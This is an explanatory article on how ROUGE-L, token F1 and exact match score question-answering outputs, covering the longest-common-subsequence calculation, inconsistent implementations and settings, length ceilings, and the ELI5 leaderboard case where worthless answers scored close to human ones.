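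Recall alone has the same weakness as containment match, since denials and lists of guesses can score 1. Recall is also more lenient, because the matching words can be scattered anywhere in the answer. This matters most when both texts are long. A paragraph on almost any subject contains words such as "of", "in" and "was", so a long answer can match part of a long reference answer without stating any of the same facts.

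## ROUGE-L: how many words are shared in the same order?

ROUGE-L gives credit only for shared words that come in the same order in both texts. Lin based it on the idea that two sentences are more similar when they share a longer sequence of words. The words don't have to be next to each other, so "Police in Ohio killed the armed gunman" still matches every word of "police killed the gunman".

### The longest common subsequence

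If you delete words from a text and keep the rest in order, you get a subsequence. "Police gunman" is a subsequence of "police killed the gunman", but "gunman police" isn't. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest one that both contain.

A 130-word answer has about 10³⁹ subsequences, far too many to try one by one. Programs instead use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and builds on the results. The program fills in a table with one row for each word of the reference and one column for each word of the model answer. Each cell holds the length of the LCS up to that point in both texts, according to two rules:

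- If the row's word and the column's word are the same, take the number diagonally above and to the left, and add 1.
- If they differ, copy the larger of the number above and the number to the left.

Positions outside the table count as 0. Here the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the other text is "the gunman police killed":

| | the | gunman | police | killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
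| killed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| gunman | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell contains the length of the longest shared sequence, 2. Both "police killed" and "the gunman" have this length, but they can't be combined into a longer sequence because they appear in opposite orders in the two texts. For two 130-word answers, the table has 16,900 cells, which a computer fills in almost instantly.

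### Recall, precision and the weight β

With m words in the reference and n in the model answer, Lin defines the score as follows:

- Recall = LCS / m
- Precision = LCS / n
- ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

If β is 1, this simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n), which is the formula for token F1 with the LCS in place of the overlap. Every word in the LCS also counts towards the overlap, so ROUGE-L cannot exceed token F1 if both clean the text the same way and use the same β.

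ROUGE-L and token F1 are equal when all the shared words come in the same order. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today". The LCS is "is today", so recall is 2/5, precision is 2/4 and ROUGE-L is 0.44. Token F1 is also 0.44 if "the" is kept. Neither measure counts "freezing" as a match for "cold".

Lin's 2005 manual for the software, *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package*, explains why the summarisation contests set β so high that only recall counted. The contests limited the length of summaries, so systems couldn't raise their recall by writing more. For texts without a length limit, the manual recommends using precision and the F-score as well, and the program gives precision and recall equal weight by default. Most answers to questions have no length limit, so equal weighting is the sensible choice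 for them.

ROUGE-L scores now usually weight precision and recall equally, but papers still describe the measure in incompatible ways. According to *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026), β is usually 1. *Can we repurpose multiple-choice question-answering models to rerank retrieved documents?* (2025) describes it as typically greater than 1, to favour recall. *Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation* (2025) defines ROUGE-L as recall alone. Leite and Soares's Google Cloud tutorial, *Evaluate Summarization* (2023), sets β to precision divided by recall, so the weight changes from one answer to the next.

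These choices matter most when the answer and the reference differ in length. Suppose a 200-word answer and a 50-word reference have an LCS of 30 words. Precision is 0.15 and recall is 0.60:

| β | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Precision divided by recall, here 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 |
| So large that only recall counts | 0.60 |

The value 1.2 seems to have started as a mistake. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, traced it through the version history of a package developed at Microsoft, whose programmers had apparently confused two options in Lin's software. One option sets the balance between precision and recall. The other belongs to a different measure, ROUGE-W, and 1.2 is a normal value for it. Grusky found that the error had raised scores in hundreds of papers, and says the package is popular in reading comprehension, which is MS MARCO's field. The caption-scoring package aac-metrics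 still uses 1.2 by default. This keeps new scores comparable with old ones from the same field, but not with scores from elsewhere that weight precision and recall equally.

### Only one sequence counts

Lin illustrates the measure with variations on "police killed the gunman". The table adds token F1, with articles kept:

| Compared with "police killed the gunman" | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
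| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1 | 0.50 |

Token F1 gives the first and second sentences the same score, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores the second lower, but its score of 0.5 is still high for a sentence that describes the opposite event.

The third sentence contains both "the gunman" and "police killed", but ROUGE-L counts only one of these, so the sentence scores no better than the second, which has the wrong meaning. Lin acknowledges this weakness. Another of Lin's measures, ROUGE-S, counts every pair of words that keeps its order, and gives the third sentence 0.33 and the second 0.17.

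ROUGE-L also doesn't measure how far apart the matching words are. In Lin's example, the sequences A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both have an LCS of four letters with the reference A B C D E F G, so both score 0.57, although only the first keeps the four letters together. In a long answer, the matching words can be spread over several paragraphs. Requiring the same order removes some of the chance matches on words such as "of" and "was", but many remain.

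### Answers of several sentences

Lin defines a second version, which uses the union LCS, for texts of more than one sentence. The program finds the LCS between each reference sentence and every sentence of the other text, then counts the reference words that appear in at least one LCS.

In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, where each symbol is a word. The other text has two sentences:

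- w1 w2 w6 w7 w8, which shares w1 w2 with the reference
- w1 w3 w8 w9 w5, which shares w1 w3 w5 with the reference

The union is w1 w2 w3 w5, so recall is 4/5. Treating the two sentences as one long sequence gives the same result here, because w1, w2, w3 and w5 appear in that order across them. If the sentences are swapped, the union still has four words, but the LCS over the whole text falls to three.

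Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a widely used package also known as rouge-score, offers both versions. Its rougeL score uses the LCS over the whole text, and its rougeLsum score uses the union version. The names are easy to confuse, and in Lin's own program ROUGE-L is the union version.

For rougeLsum, Google's package and Hugging Face's wrapper around it treat each line break as the end of a sentence. If neither text has a line break, each counts as one sentence and rougeLsum equals rougeL. Most reference answers and model answers don't put each sentence on a new line, so a researcher who wants the union version has to split them into sentences first, which Google's package has an option to do.

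### What word order adds and what it costs

Suppose the reference answer is "Warm air rises. Cool air sinks." One model gives the same two facts in the other order, and another model gets both facts wrong. With each sentence on its own line, the scores are:

| Model answer | Correct? | Token F1 | rougeL | rougeLsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool air sinks. Warm air rises. | Yes | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Warm air sinks. Cool air rises. | No | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

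The false answer has the higher rougeL because it has "warm air … cool air" in the same order as the reference. rougeL can match only one of the correct answer's two sentences at a time.

The union version doesn't penalize the change of order, but it gives the false answer a perfect score. The reference sentence "Warm air rises" shares "warm air" with the first false sentence and "air rises" with the second, and together these cover all three words. An older method, which Lin also describes, counts only the best match for each reference sentence, and would give the correct answer 1 and the false one 0.67.

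Sentence order does sometimes affect meaning. *OrderSum* (Kwon and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a summary about a cancer treatment. The first sentence describes the treatment, the second says that it is still being tested on animals, and the third begins "Despite this" and reports massive investment. If the last two sentences change places, "this" no longer refers to the lack of human trials. An explanation of a process can likewise go wrong when its steps are out of order.

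Kwon and Lee tested how well different scores detect changes in sentence order. They took three sentences about a plane struck by lightning, put them in all six possible orders, and scored every version against every other. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words in any order, was always 1. A version of ROUGE-L that matches each sentence with its best counterpart was also always 1. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, fell only slightly when the order changed, to between 0.97 and 0.99. Only the LCS over the whole text clearly detected the changes.

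This sensitivity to order is useful for a story or a procedure, but many long answers have no natural order. An answer to "Why did the Roman Empire fall?" might give five reasons, and a different order would be just as good. If the reasons are equally long and share no words, reversing their order reduces rougeL from 1 to 0.2, even though the sentences themselves are unchanged. Token F1 and rougeLsum with proper sentence breaks would both stay at 1.

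The effect is smaller when the texts match only in part. Kwon and Lee selected news article sentences that overlapped well with reference summaries, then looked for the order with the highest ROUGE-L. Reordering them raised ROUGE-L from 39.98 to 44.11 on a 100-point scale, while ROUGE-1 stayed at 56.29. On three other datasets, the gains were between 1.7 and 3.1 points. These are upper limits for those sentences, because the researchers used the reference summaries to choose the order.

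ROUGE-L compares words, not meanings, and its score depends on word order. Some researchers choose it because they believe otherwise. For example, *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) uses it for free-text answers on the grounds that it measures similarity of meaning "regardless of word order".

### Stemming and other cleaning

Stemming removes word endings before the comparison, so that different forms of a word can match. The usual method is the Porter stemmer, a set of rules that removes endings such as "-ing" and "-ment". With stemming, "kill" matches "killed", and the score for "police kill the gunman" in Lin's example rises from 0.75 to 1. "The gunman kill police" stays at 0.50 because its words are in a different order from the reference. Stemming doesn't help with synonyms, and it occasionally matches words with different meanings, such as "universe" and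 "university", which the Porter stemmer reduces to "univers".

Stemming is off by default in Lin's program. Lin tested ROUGE-L with and without it on summaries of single documents, and stemming made no difference to how closely the scores tracked human ratings. It could still change the scores themselves a lot, since it can raise every system's score by a similar amount. This makes scores hard to compare when one paper uses stemming and another doesn't.

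The rest of the cleaning also differs from SQuAD's. Lin's program keeps articles and other common words by default. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, a tool that imitates Google's package, replaces punctuation with spaces by default, according to its documentation. The date "2023-03-16" therefore becomes three tokens, and its ROUGE-L against "16 March, 2023" is 0.33. After SQuAD's cleaning, the two dates would share no tokens.

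The default tokenizer in Google's ROUGE package drops text outside the basic Latin character set, according to the PyPI page for kurenai, a newer package meant to replace Google's. A Russian or Japanese answer would then have few or no words left to compare, however good it was.

Packages also handle multiple reference answers differently. In his manual, Lin recommends using the best match for definition questions, because matching one acceptable answer is enough. For summaries, he recommends the average over all references, which is the program's default. Lightning AI's tool uses the best match by default.

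### Grusky's review of published scores

Grusky searched more than 100,000 machine learning papers published through 2022 and found 2,834 that reported ROUGE scores. Only 5% listed their settings, and only 35% cited the software they had used. Of those citations, 76% were to packages with scoring errors. By Grusky's criteria, 20% of the evaluations gave enough information for someone else to repeat them, either in the paper or by releasing complete scoring code.

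To see how much the missing details matter, Grusky scored one very simple system many times. The system, Lead-3, summarises a news article by copying its first three sentences. The baseline was Lin's program with balanced F-scores, no stemming and the dataset's own sentence breaks. Changing one setting at a time had these effects on ROUGE-L:

| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| No sentence breaks | −11.17 |
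| A sentence break at every full stop | −3.44 |
| Common words removed | −0.99 |
| β of 1.2 | +1.21 |
| Stemming | +1.31 |
| Recall instead of the F-score | +9.92 |

For comparison, the top five models on this dataset differed by an average of 0.53 points, so an undisclosed choice about stemming could easily change their order. The models PEGASUS and BART had published ROUGE-L scores of 41.11 and 40.90. Grusky concluded that PEGASUS's score used stemming and BART's didn't. The 0.21-point lead is much smaller than the effect of stemming on Lead-3, so it is weak evidence of which model wrote better summaries.

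The test used one system and one dataset, so the exact figures won't apply to question answering. Sentence breaks, for instance, have no effect when both texts are one sentence long, but they could matter a lot for paragraph-length answers.

Grusky also ran 17 packages on the same summaries and compared their scores with those from Lin's program. Google's rougeL gave a different score for 97% of the summaries. Grusky counts these mismatches as errors, but many probably come from the difference between the whole-text LCS and the union LCS, which Google's documentation explains. Google's rougeLsum matched Lin's program every time without stemming but differed in 19% of cases with stemming.

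The 76% figure therefore includes packages with very different problems. Google's package accounts for 183 of the 755 papers that cited faulty software. At least 57% of the papers citing any software used a faulty package other than Google's. Some of those packages had severe errors. For example, the package called rouge gave the wrong ROUGE-L score for every summary.

Lead-3 uses the first three sentences of each article as its summary. As a demonstration, Grusky chose a package and settings that raised its ROUGE-L from 36.58 to 73.89 without changing the summaries. The best real model scored 44.57.

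### What has changed since

There is no comparable review of recent papers. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two conferences in 2023. Of those that used ROUGE, 62.6% gave no implementation details, which is close to the 65% in Grusky's review that cited no software. This figure can't show whether Grusky's review changed anything, because Grusky presented it at one of the same conferences, too late to influence most of the papers.

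Some later papers report more detail. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) lists its full ROUGE settings and cites Grusky's review as the reason. *References Matter* (2025) lists the options it used, including stemming and taking the best match among several references. Both use a package called sacrerouge, but the package name alone may not be enough, because sacrerouge contains both a wrapper around Lin's program, which passed all of Grusky's tests, and a separate rewrite, which didn't.

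*Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (2023) found three ROUGE implementations in use in its field. It reports its main results using Google's and repeats them with a second package in an appendix, so readers can compare the new system with earlier ones on the same basis.

The most common software has changed less. The latest release of Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* (2022) is version 0.1.2, the one Grusky tested. The rouge package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, also remains at the tested version, 1.0.1. In March 2023 a user reported on GitHub that rouge's code doesn't match the formula in the paper, and the issue is still open.

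### Reading a ROUGE-L score

A ROUGE-L score for long answers means little unless the paper states the package and version, whether it used rougeL or rougeLsum, how it split sentences, and whether it applied stemming. The value of β and the treatment of multiple references also matter. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022) uses the column heading ROUGE-L, but its description of the method shows that the scores are rougeLsum with stemming. Because the paper names the package and these settings, readers can avoid comparing its scores with another paper's rougeL.

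Comparing ROUGE-L scores can be misleading when they were computed in different ways. Kwon and Lee's best system scores 30.52 on the news dataset that Grusky used, while Grusky reports 36.58 for Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of an article. But Kwon and Lee computed the LCS over the whole text, and Grusky used the union version. By Kwon and Lee's method, Lead-3 scores only 25.08, which is lower than their system's score.

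## The same answers scored by all three measures

If the reference answer has m words, the model answer has n words, and they share c words, token F1 is 2c / (m + n). ROUGE-L with β = 1 is 2L / (m + n), where L is the length of their longest common subsequence in words.

Some papers use a different but equivalent formula for F1. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), for instance, divides 2 by the sum of m/c and n/c.

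Since L can't be larger than c, ROUGE-L can't exceed F1. If the two texts are identical, all three scores are 1. Otherwise exact match is 0, and the other two scores can't be lower than that. This gives a fixed order:

Exact match ≤ ROUGE-L ≤ token F1

The gap between token F1 and ROUGE-L is 2(c − L) / (m + n), where c is the number of shared words, L is the length of the longest common subsequence, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. Only word order can cause this gap. If the reference is a single word, there is no gap, because one shared word can't be out of order. The gap can be large for longer texts. One of Lin's examples is "gunman the killed police", the exact reverse of "police killed the gunman". With articles kept, its F1 is 1 but its ROUGE-L is 0.25, since no two words keep their order.

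The order still holds when a question has several reference answers. The F1 against the reference with the highest ROUGE-L is at least as high as that ROUGE-L, and the best F1 over all the references can't be lower than that F1. The order also holds for averages over a benchmark.

### When the order breaks

ROUGE-L can exceed F1 if a program computes the two scores under different rules. The table shows three ways this can happen:

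| Difference in the rules | Reference answer | Model answer | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ROUGE-L keeps articles | the Senate | the Supreme Court | 0 | 0.40 |
| F1 counts each distinct word once | very very cold | very very hot | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L uses Lin's union formula | Ice floats. Ice melts. | Ice | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The first case is the most likely, because question-answering programs usually delete articles and ROUGE programs usually keep them. To avoid the second case, *CollabFlow* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, specifies that F1 must count repeated words. In the third case, the one-word answer "Ice" matches once in each reference sentence, which would give it a precision of 2. Precision can't exceed 1, so a program has to stop one answer word from matching twice.

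Published scores don't always follow this order. In *LitSeg* (2026), which tests systems on questions about literary works, ROUGE-L is slightly higher than F1 for every system (0.263 versus 0.258 for one of them), so the two scores can't both have been computed with the formulas above on identically cleaned texts.

Exact match can also exceed F1 in one case, when cleaning leaves both the predicted and reference answers empty. If a question asks for a blood type and both answers are "A", SQuAD's cleaning deletes the letter from each. The two empty strings match exactly, but F1 becomes 0/0, so the program needs a separate rule for it.

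### A one-word reference answer

Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1936 Summer Olympics, and the reference answer is "Berlin". From here on, all scores use SQuAD's cleaning, and ROUGE-L uses one longest common subsequence over the whole text.

| Model answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 1936 Summer Olympics were held in Berlin | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
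| Not Berlin | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The full sentence has seven words after cleaning, one of which matches, so its score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 7) = 0.25. The denial has only two words, so it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. Exact match gives the correct sentence and the denial the same score, and the other two measures score the denial higher.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test methods for detecting false answers, gives similar examples from real models. The scores in this table follow from the formulas:

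| Reference answer | Model answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 and ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | Yes | 0 | 0.15 |
| Relief | Elevation | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | No | 0 | 0.50 |

The second question asks for one element that a topographic map shows, and the study treats the two words as equivalent in that context. Like some earlier work, it used a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 as the pass mark, so both correct answers fail and the answer with the wrong number of episodes passes.

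### A one-sentence reference answer

Word order matters more when the reference is a sentence. Suppose the question is "Why does ice float?" and the reference answer has 16 words: "Ice floats because water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water." Exact match is 0 for every answer in this table:

| Model answer | Correct? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than liquid water because water expands when it freezes, so ice floats. | Yes | 1.00 | 0.56 |
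| Ice floats because water contracts when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | No | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Freezing makes water take up more room, which lowers its density. | Yes | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The reference answer, followed by 48 more words | Depends on the extra words | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first answer has the same 16 words as the reference, so its F1 is perfect. Its longest common subsequence has nine words, "ice because water expands when it freezes so ice", so its ROUGE-L is 18/32. The change of order lowers ROUGE-L as much as replacing seven of the 16 words would, even though the explanation is the same.

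One wrong word makes the second answer false. It says that water contracts on freezing, but then ice would be denser than water and would sink. The other 15 words match the reference in order, so token F1 and ROUGE-L are both 30/32. This false answer has a higher ROUGE-L score than the other three.

The third answer is a good short explanation, but it shares only the word "water" with the reference. "Freezing" doesn't match "freezes", and "density" doesn't match "dense". With 11 words in the answer, token F1 and ROUGE-L are both 2/27, or 0.07. If stemming matched "freezing" with "freezes", they would rise only to 4/27, or 0.15.

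The last answer contains the whole reference in order, so recall is 1, but precision is 16/64, which lowers both token F1 and ROUGE-L to 0.40. Both scores would be the same whether the 48 extra words were nonsense or a useful account of why lakes freeze from the top.

### The highest possible score for a given length

The last answer in the ice table has the highest score possible for its length, because no answer can match more words than the reference contains. For an answer at least as long as the reference, the ceiling for both F1 and ROUGE-L is

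2m / (m + n)

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the answer's length to the reference's. It is 0.67 when the answer is twice as long as the reference, 0.50 at three times, 0.40 at four times and 0.20 at nine times. An answer shorter than the reference also has a ceiling, 2n / (m + n), because it has too few words to match the whole reference.

| Length of model answer | 3-word reference | 16-word reference | 130-word reference |
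|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 100 words | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 200 words | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 400 words | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

A 20-word answer can be too long for one benchmark and too short for another. Against a 130-word reference, the average length in ELI5, even a perfect 20-word summary can't score above 0.27.

The ceiling helps explain how Chen and colleagues moved F1 on LoCoMo by 34 points just by changing the answering prompt. It also makes a fixed pass mark risky. With a one-word reference, an answer longer than five words cannot reach 0.3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers that use a ROUGE-L pass mark of 0.5, which limits the answer to three words.

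*The Illusion of Progress* shows what this does to measured accuracy. Its researchers asked Mistral-7B 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and told it to answer as briefly as possible. They then counted correct answers in two ways, with a ROUGE-L of 0.3 as the pass mark and with an LLM judge:

| Prompt | Correct by ROUGE-L | Correct by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 7.8% | 39.0% |
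| Instruction and five sample answers | 20.9% | 35.8% |

After the model saw sample answers in the expected short form, its accuracy by ROUGE-L nearly tripled, while its accuracy by the judge fell slightly. The study also reports that answers of more than 100 tokens scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L whether they were right or wrong. A 100-word answer would need a reference of at least 18 words to score 0.3, and most references in short-answer benchmarks are far shorter.

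This can distort research that uses ROUGE-L to decide which answers are false. One of the detection methods in *The Illusion of Progress* counts the words in an answer and treats longer answers as more suspicious. The study scored each method by how often it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Mistral's answers to the instruction-only prompt, word counting scored 0.934 when ROUGE-L decided which answers were false, but 0.634 when the LLM judge did. Under ROUGE-L, word counting was largely predicting which answers were too long to pass. Santilli and colleagues found a similar pattern across four models and four datasets, where detecting errors by length looked competitive under word-overlap measures but came last under LLM judges.

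Longer answers also score lower when the references are long. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, sorted answers from seven models into five groups by length. On all three of their benchmarks, ROUGE-L fell as the answers got longer, which they attribute to extra text that lowers precision. Some of the drop could reflect wrong answers, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that these tend to be longer than correct ones, but extra length lowers the highest possible score equally for true and false answers.

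When the reference is a paragraph long, answer length usually isn't the main limit on the score. A 200-word answer to a 130-word reference could reach an F1 or ROUGE-L of 0.79, so if it scores 0.20, most of the loss comes from different wording. Comparing an answer's score with the highest score possible at that length shows how much of the loss could be due to length alone.

Extra words don't limit recall in this way and can even raise it, because a longer answer has more chances to match words in the reference by accident.

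### Why unrelated answers still score above 0

Many accidental matches come from common words. The only words that SQuAD's cleaning removes are the articles, so "of", "is", "it" and "because" count as much as "water" or "expands". For example, suppose the answer to the question about ice is "People rent because it is cheaper when they move often, so it is less risky than buying." It has 17 words and shares seven with the reference: "because", "it", "is", "when", "so", "less" and "than".

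| Answer to "Why does ice float?" | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about renting | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| The correct paraphrase about freezing | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The sentence about renting was easy to construct because explanations often follow the same pattern, in which one thing happens because of another and so something is less or more than something else. It has a higher F1 than the reference answer with 48 words added. Its ROUGE-L is only a little lower than its F1, because six of the seven shared words appear in the same order.

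Very short answers rarely match by accident, because two unrelated names or dates usually have no word in common. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that random guesses on SQuAD scored 1.3% on exact match and 4.3% on F1, so the guesses that didn't match exactly had an average F1 of about 3%.

Paragraphs are different because each contains many common words, often several times. Suppose two 130-word paragraphs, one about volcanoes and one about tax, each contain "of", "and" and "to" four times, "in" and "is" three times, and "it", "that", "for" and "on" twice. That makes 26 matches, so F1 is at least 26/130, or 0.20, even if no word about the subject matches. ROUGE-L will usually be lower, but not 0, because the four occurrences of "of" form a common subsequence of four words, and other shared words between them can make it longer.

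Scores for long answers therefore fall in only part of the range from 0 to 1. Bad answers score well above 0 because they share common words with the reference, and good answers score well below 1 because they differ from it in length and wording. A score of 0.20 is some evidence that an answer is partly correct when the reference has three words, but when the reference is a paragraph, the score may reflect only common English words that appear in both texts.

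One remedy is to delete common words before scoring. According to *Tomayto, Tomahto*, papers often do this for exact match and F1. The sentence about renting would score 0 if the deleted words included all seven that it shares with the reference, but the correct paraphrase would still share only "water" with the reference.

Lin's program offers a list of about 600 common words to remove, but the list includes numbers and the names of days and months, according to the documentation of Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022). Using this list on a question about a date could delete most of the answer. Google's package has no option to remove common words, partly for this reason and partly because the list has no clear licence.

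### Which differences separate the scores

If F1 is high and exact match is 0, the answer has most of the reference's words but not its exact form. If F1 is clearly higher than ROUGE-L, the words they share are in a different order in the answer than in the reference. Neither pattern shows whether the answer is correct. A paraphrase, a false word or a long addition usually affects F1 and ROUGE-L almost equally, so agreement between these two scores is not independent evidence about the answer.

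*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this works on real short answers. It tests models on eight benchmarks of questions about images, with 50,606 questions in total, and applies the same cleaning for all three measures. The table compares one model, InternVL3-8B, with four versions that received extra training on 20 examples without answers from each benchmark:

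| Version | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.67 | 70.14 | 70.22 |
| TTRL | 66.63 | 69.82 | 69.88 |
| SCOPE | 66.67 | 69.69 | 69.75 |
| TTRV | 66.37 | 69.73 | 69.79 |
| TTIQ | 66.94 | 70.69 | 70.76 |

ROUGE-L adds almost no information to F1 here, because the two scores differ by less than 0.1 points in every row and rank the five versions in the same order. Many reference answers are single words such as "stove" or "red", for which the two measures give identical scores.

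Exact match ranks the models differently from F1 and ROUGE-L. All four trained versions beat the original model on exact match, but three of them score below it on F1 and ROUGE-L. SCOPE comes second on exact match and last on the other two. Those three kinds of training increased the number of perfect matches, but the remaining answers overlapped less with the references. The differences are under one point for F1 and at most one point for exact match, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these versions gives more correct answers.

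## What happened on ELI5, a benchmark of paragraph-length answers

In April 2021, a system by Krishna and colleagues led the public leaderboard for ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with paragraph-length answers. They then tested the scores used to rank it. An answer that only repeated the question five times got a higher ROUGE-L score than two published systems. Their own system also scored higher than human-written answers, though people strongly preferred the human answers.

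The leaderboard is part of *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), which combines eleven datasets and links them to the same copy of Wikipedia. KILT's version of ELI5 has 272,634 training questions, 1,507 validation questions with public answers, and 600 test questions with hidden answers. Each question has about 12 reference answers on average, all from Reddit users, and only the best match counts toward the score.

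In Krishna and colleagues' system, a retriever finds seven Wikipedia passages related to the question, and a language model reads them and writes an answer. The answers average 187 words.

### Worthless answers and human answers

To learn what a good or bad score looks like on ELI5, Krishna and colleagues scored two kinds of worthless answer and some human ones. These are the results on the validation questions:

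| Answer | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer from the training set | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| RAG | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Longest of seven retrieved training answers | 26.9 | 21.1 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Longest human reference answer | 26.7 | 21.2 |
| Best-matching pair of human reference answers | 29.5 | 26.2 |

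RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that also look up passages before answering. RAG scored slightly lower on both F1 and ROUGE-L than answers picked at random from other questions. The same happened on the hidden test questions, where Krishna and colleagues submitted the random answers to the public leaderboard as "Metrics Test". The random answers scored 17.1 on F1 and 15.5 on ROUGE-L, while RAG scored 14.5 and 14.1.

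The retrieved training answers, by contrast, probably did answer many of the validation questions. For each question, the retriever found the seven most similar training questions, and the longest of their answers became the model answer. When crowdworkers checked 300 validation questions, 81% had at least one paraphrase in the training set. The high scores of the copied answers are therefore mainly a problem with the benchmark, because a system can score well on it by repeating what it has already seen.

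Human answers scored only a little higher than worthless ones. The longest human answer scored 8.9 points above a random answer on F1 and 5.0 points above it on ROUGE-L, but only 1.2 points above a copy of the question on ROUGE-L. The best-matching pair of human answers scored higher, but Krishna and colleagues chose that pair for its overlap, so its score overstates how similar human answers usually are.

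Two features of the test also lower the human scores. Reddit users can read the existing answers before they write, and may deliberately add something different. A human answer is scored against only the other references for its question, while a system's answer is scored against all of them.

### Opposite rankings

The longest human answer scores higher than the system's answer on F1 (26.7 to 25.6) but lower on ROUGE-L (21.2 to 24.4). Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers both answers in random order and asked which answered the question better. In 203 ratings, volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with 18% ties. Of the 86 ratings that compared factual correctness, 76% favoured the human answer and 2% the system's.

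F1 therefore had the right order here, but only by 1.1 points, which doesn't show how strong the preference was. It also ranked the retrieved training answers slightly above the human ones. F1 and ROUGE-L also disagree on the worthless answers, as the random answer scores higher than the copied question on F1 but lower on ROUGE-L.

They even disagree about two settings of the same system. A language model chooses each next word at random from a group of likely candidates, and a setting called p determines how large this group is. At p = 0.6, the model chooses from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least 60%. At p = 0.9 the group is larger, so the answers vary more. The scores below are for the test questions, and the last two columns give the share of human votes for each setting, with ties left out:

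| Setting | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Answers the question better | More coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 25.4 | 21.5 | 30% | 50% |
| p = 0.6 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 41% | 27% |

A researcher using F1 would choose 0.9, and one using ROUGE-L would choose 0.6. The volunteers found the answers at 0.6 more relevant and those at 0.9 more coherent, so there may be no single correct ranking for a score to match.

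The human votes also have limits, because most of the 20 volunteers were computer science graduate students who often didn't know the topic and found it hard to judge whether an answer was correct (later studies used experts). The volunteers needed about two minutes for each pair. In interviews, they said both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually went off topic. Going off topic lowers an answer's score only slightly under either measure if the style, and with it most of the common words, stays the same.

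### How a non-answer earns its score

One of Krishna and colleagues' examples is a question about protecting electronics from solar flares:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A training answer about fast lanes and slow lanes | 19.4 |
| A human answer about sealed metal containers | 18.6 |
| A repetitive answer from the system, given random passages | 24.8 |

The answer about lanes is unrelated to the question, but it is written in the same conversational style as the references and shares their common words. The copied question also matches some content words, because it names the things the references discuss. Having about 12 references raises both scores, because each one is another chance of an accidental match.

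Length matters too. Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers short and scored what was left. They also repeated the shortened text until it was as long as the original answer:

| Share of the answer kept | Average tokens kept | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L after repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37.0 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

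The first tenth of an answer, usually a sentence or so, scored higher than RAG's complete answers. The first fifth came within half a point of the longest human answer. After that, the gains were small, and the second half, which had more than 90 tokens, added only one point.

Repeating the text helped much less than continuing it. Ten copies of the answer's first tenth scored 18.2, compared with 24.4 for the full answer, so most of the gain came from new words rather than length.

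Xian and colleagues found lower ROUGE-L scores for longer answers, but they compared different answers, whereas Krishna and colleagues compared answers with shortened versions of themselves. Shortening an answer that is already shorter than the reference also lowers the highest ROUGE-L score it can get.

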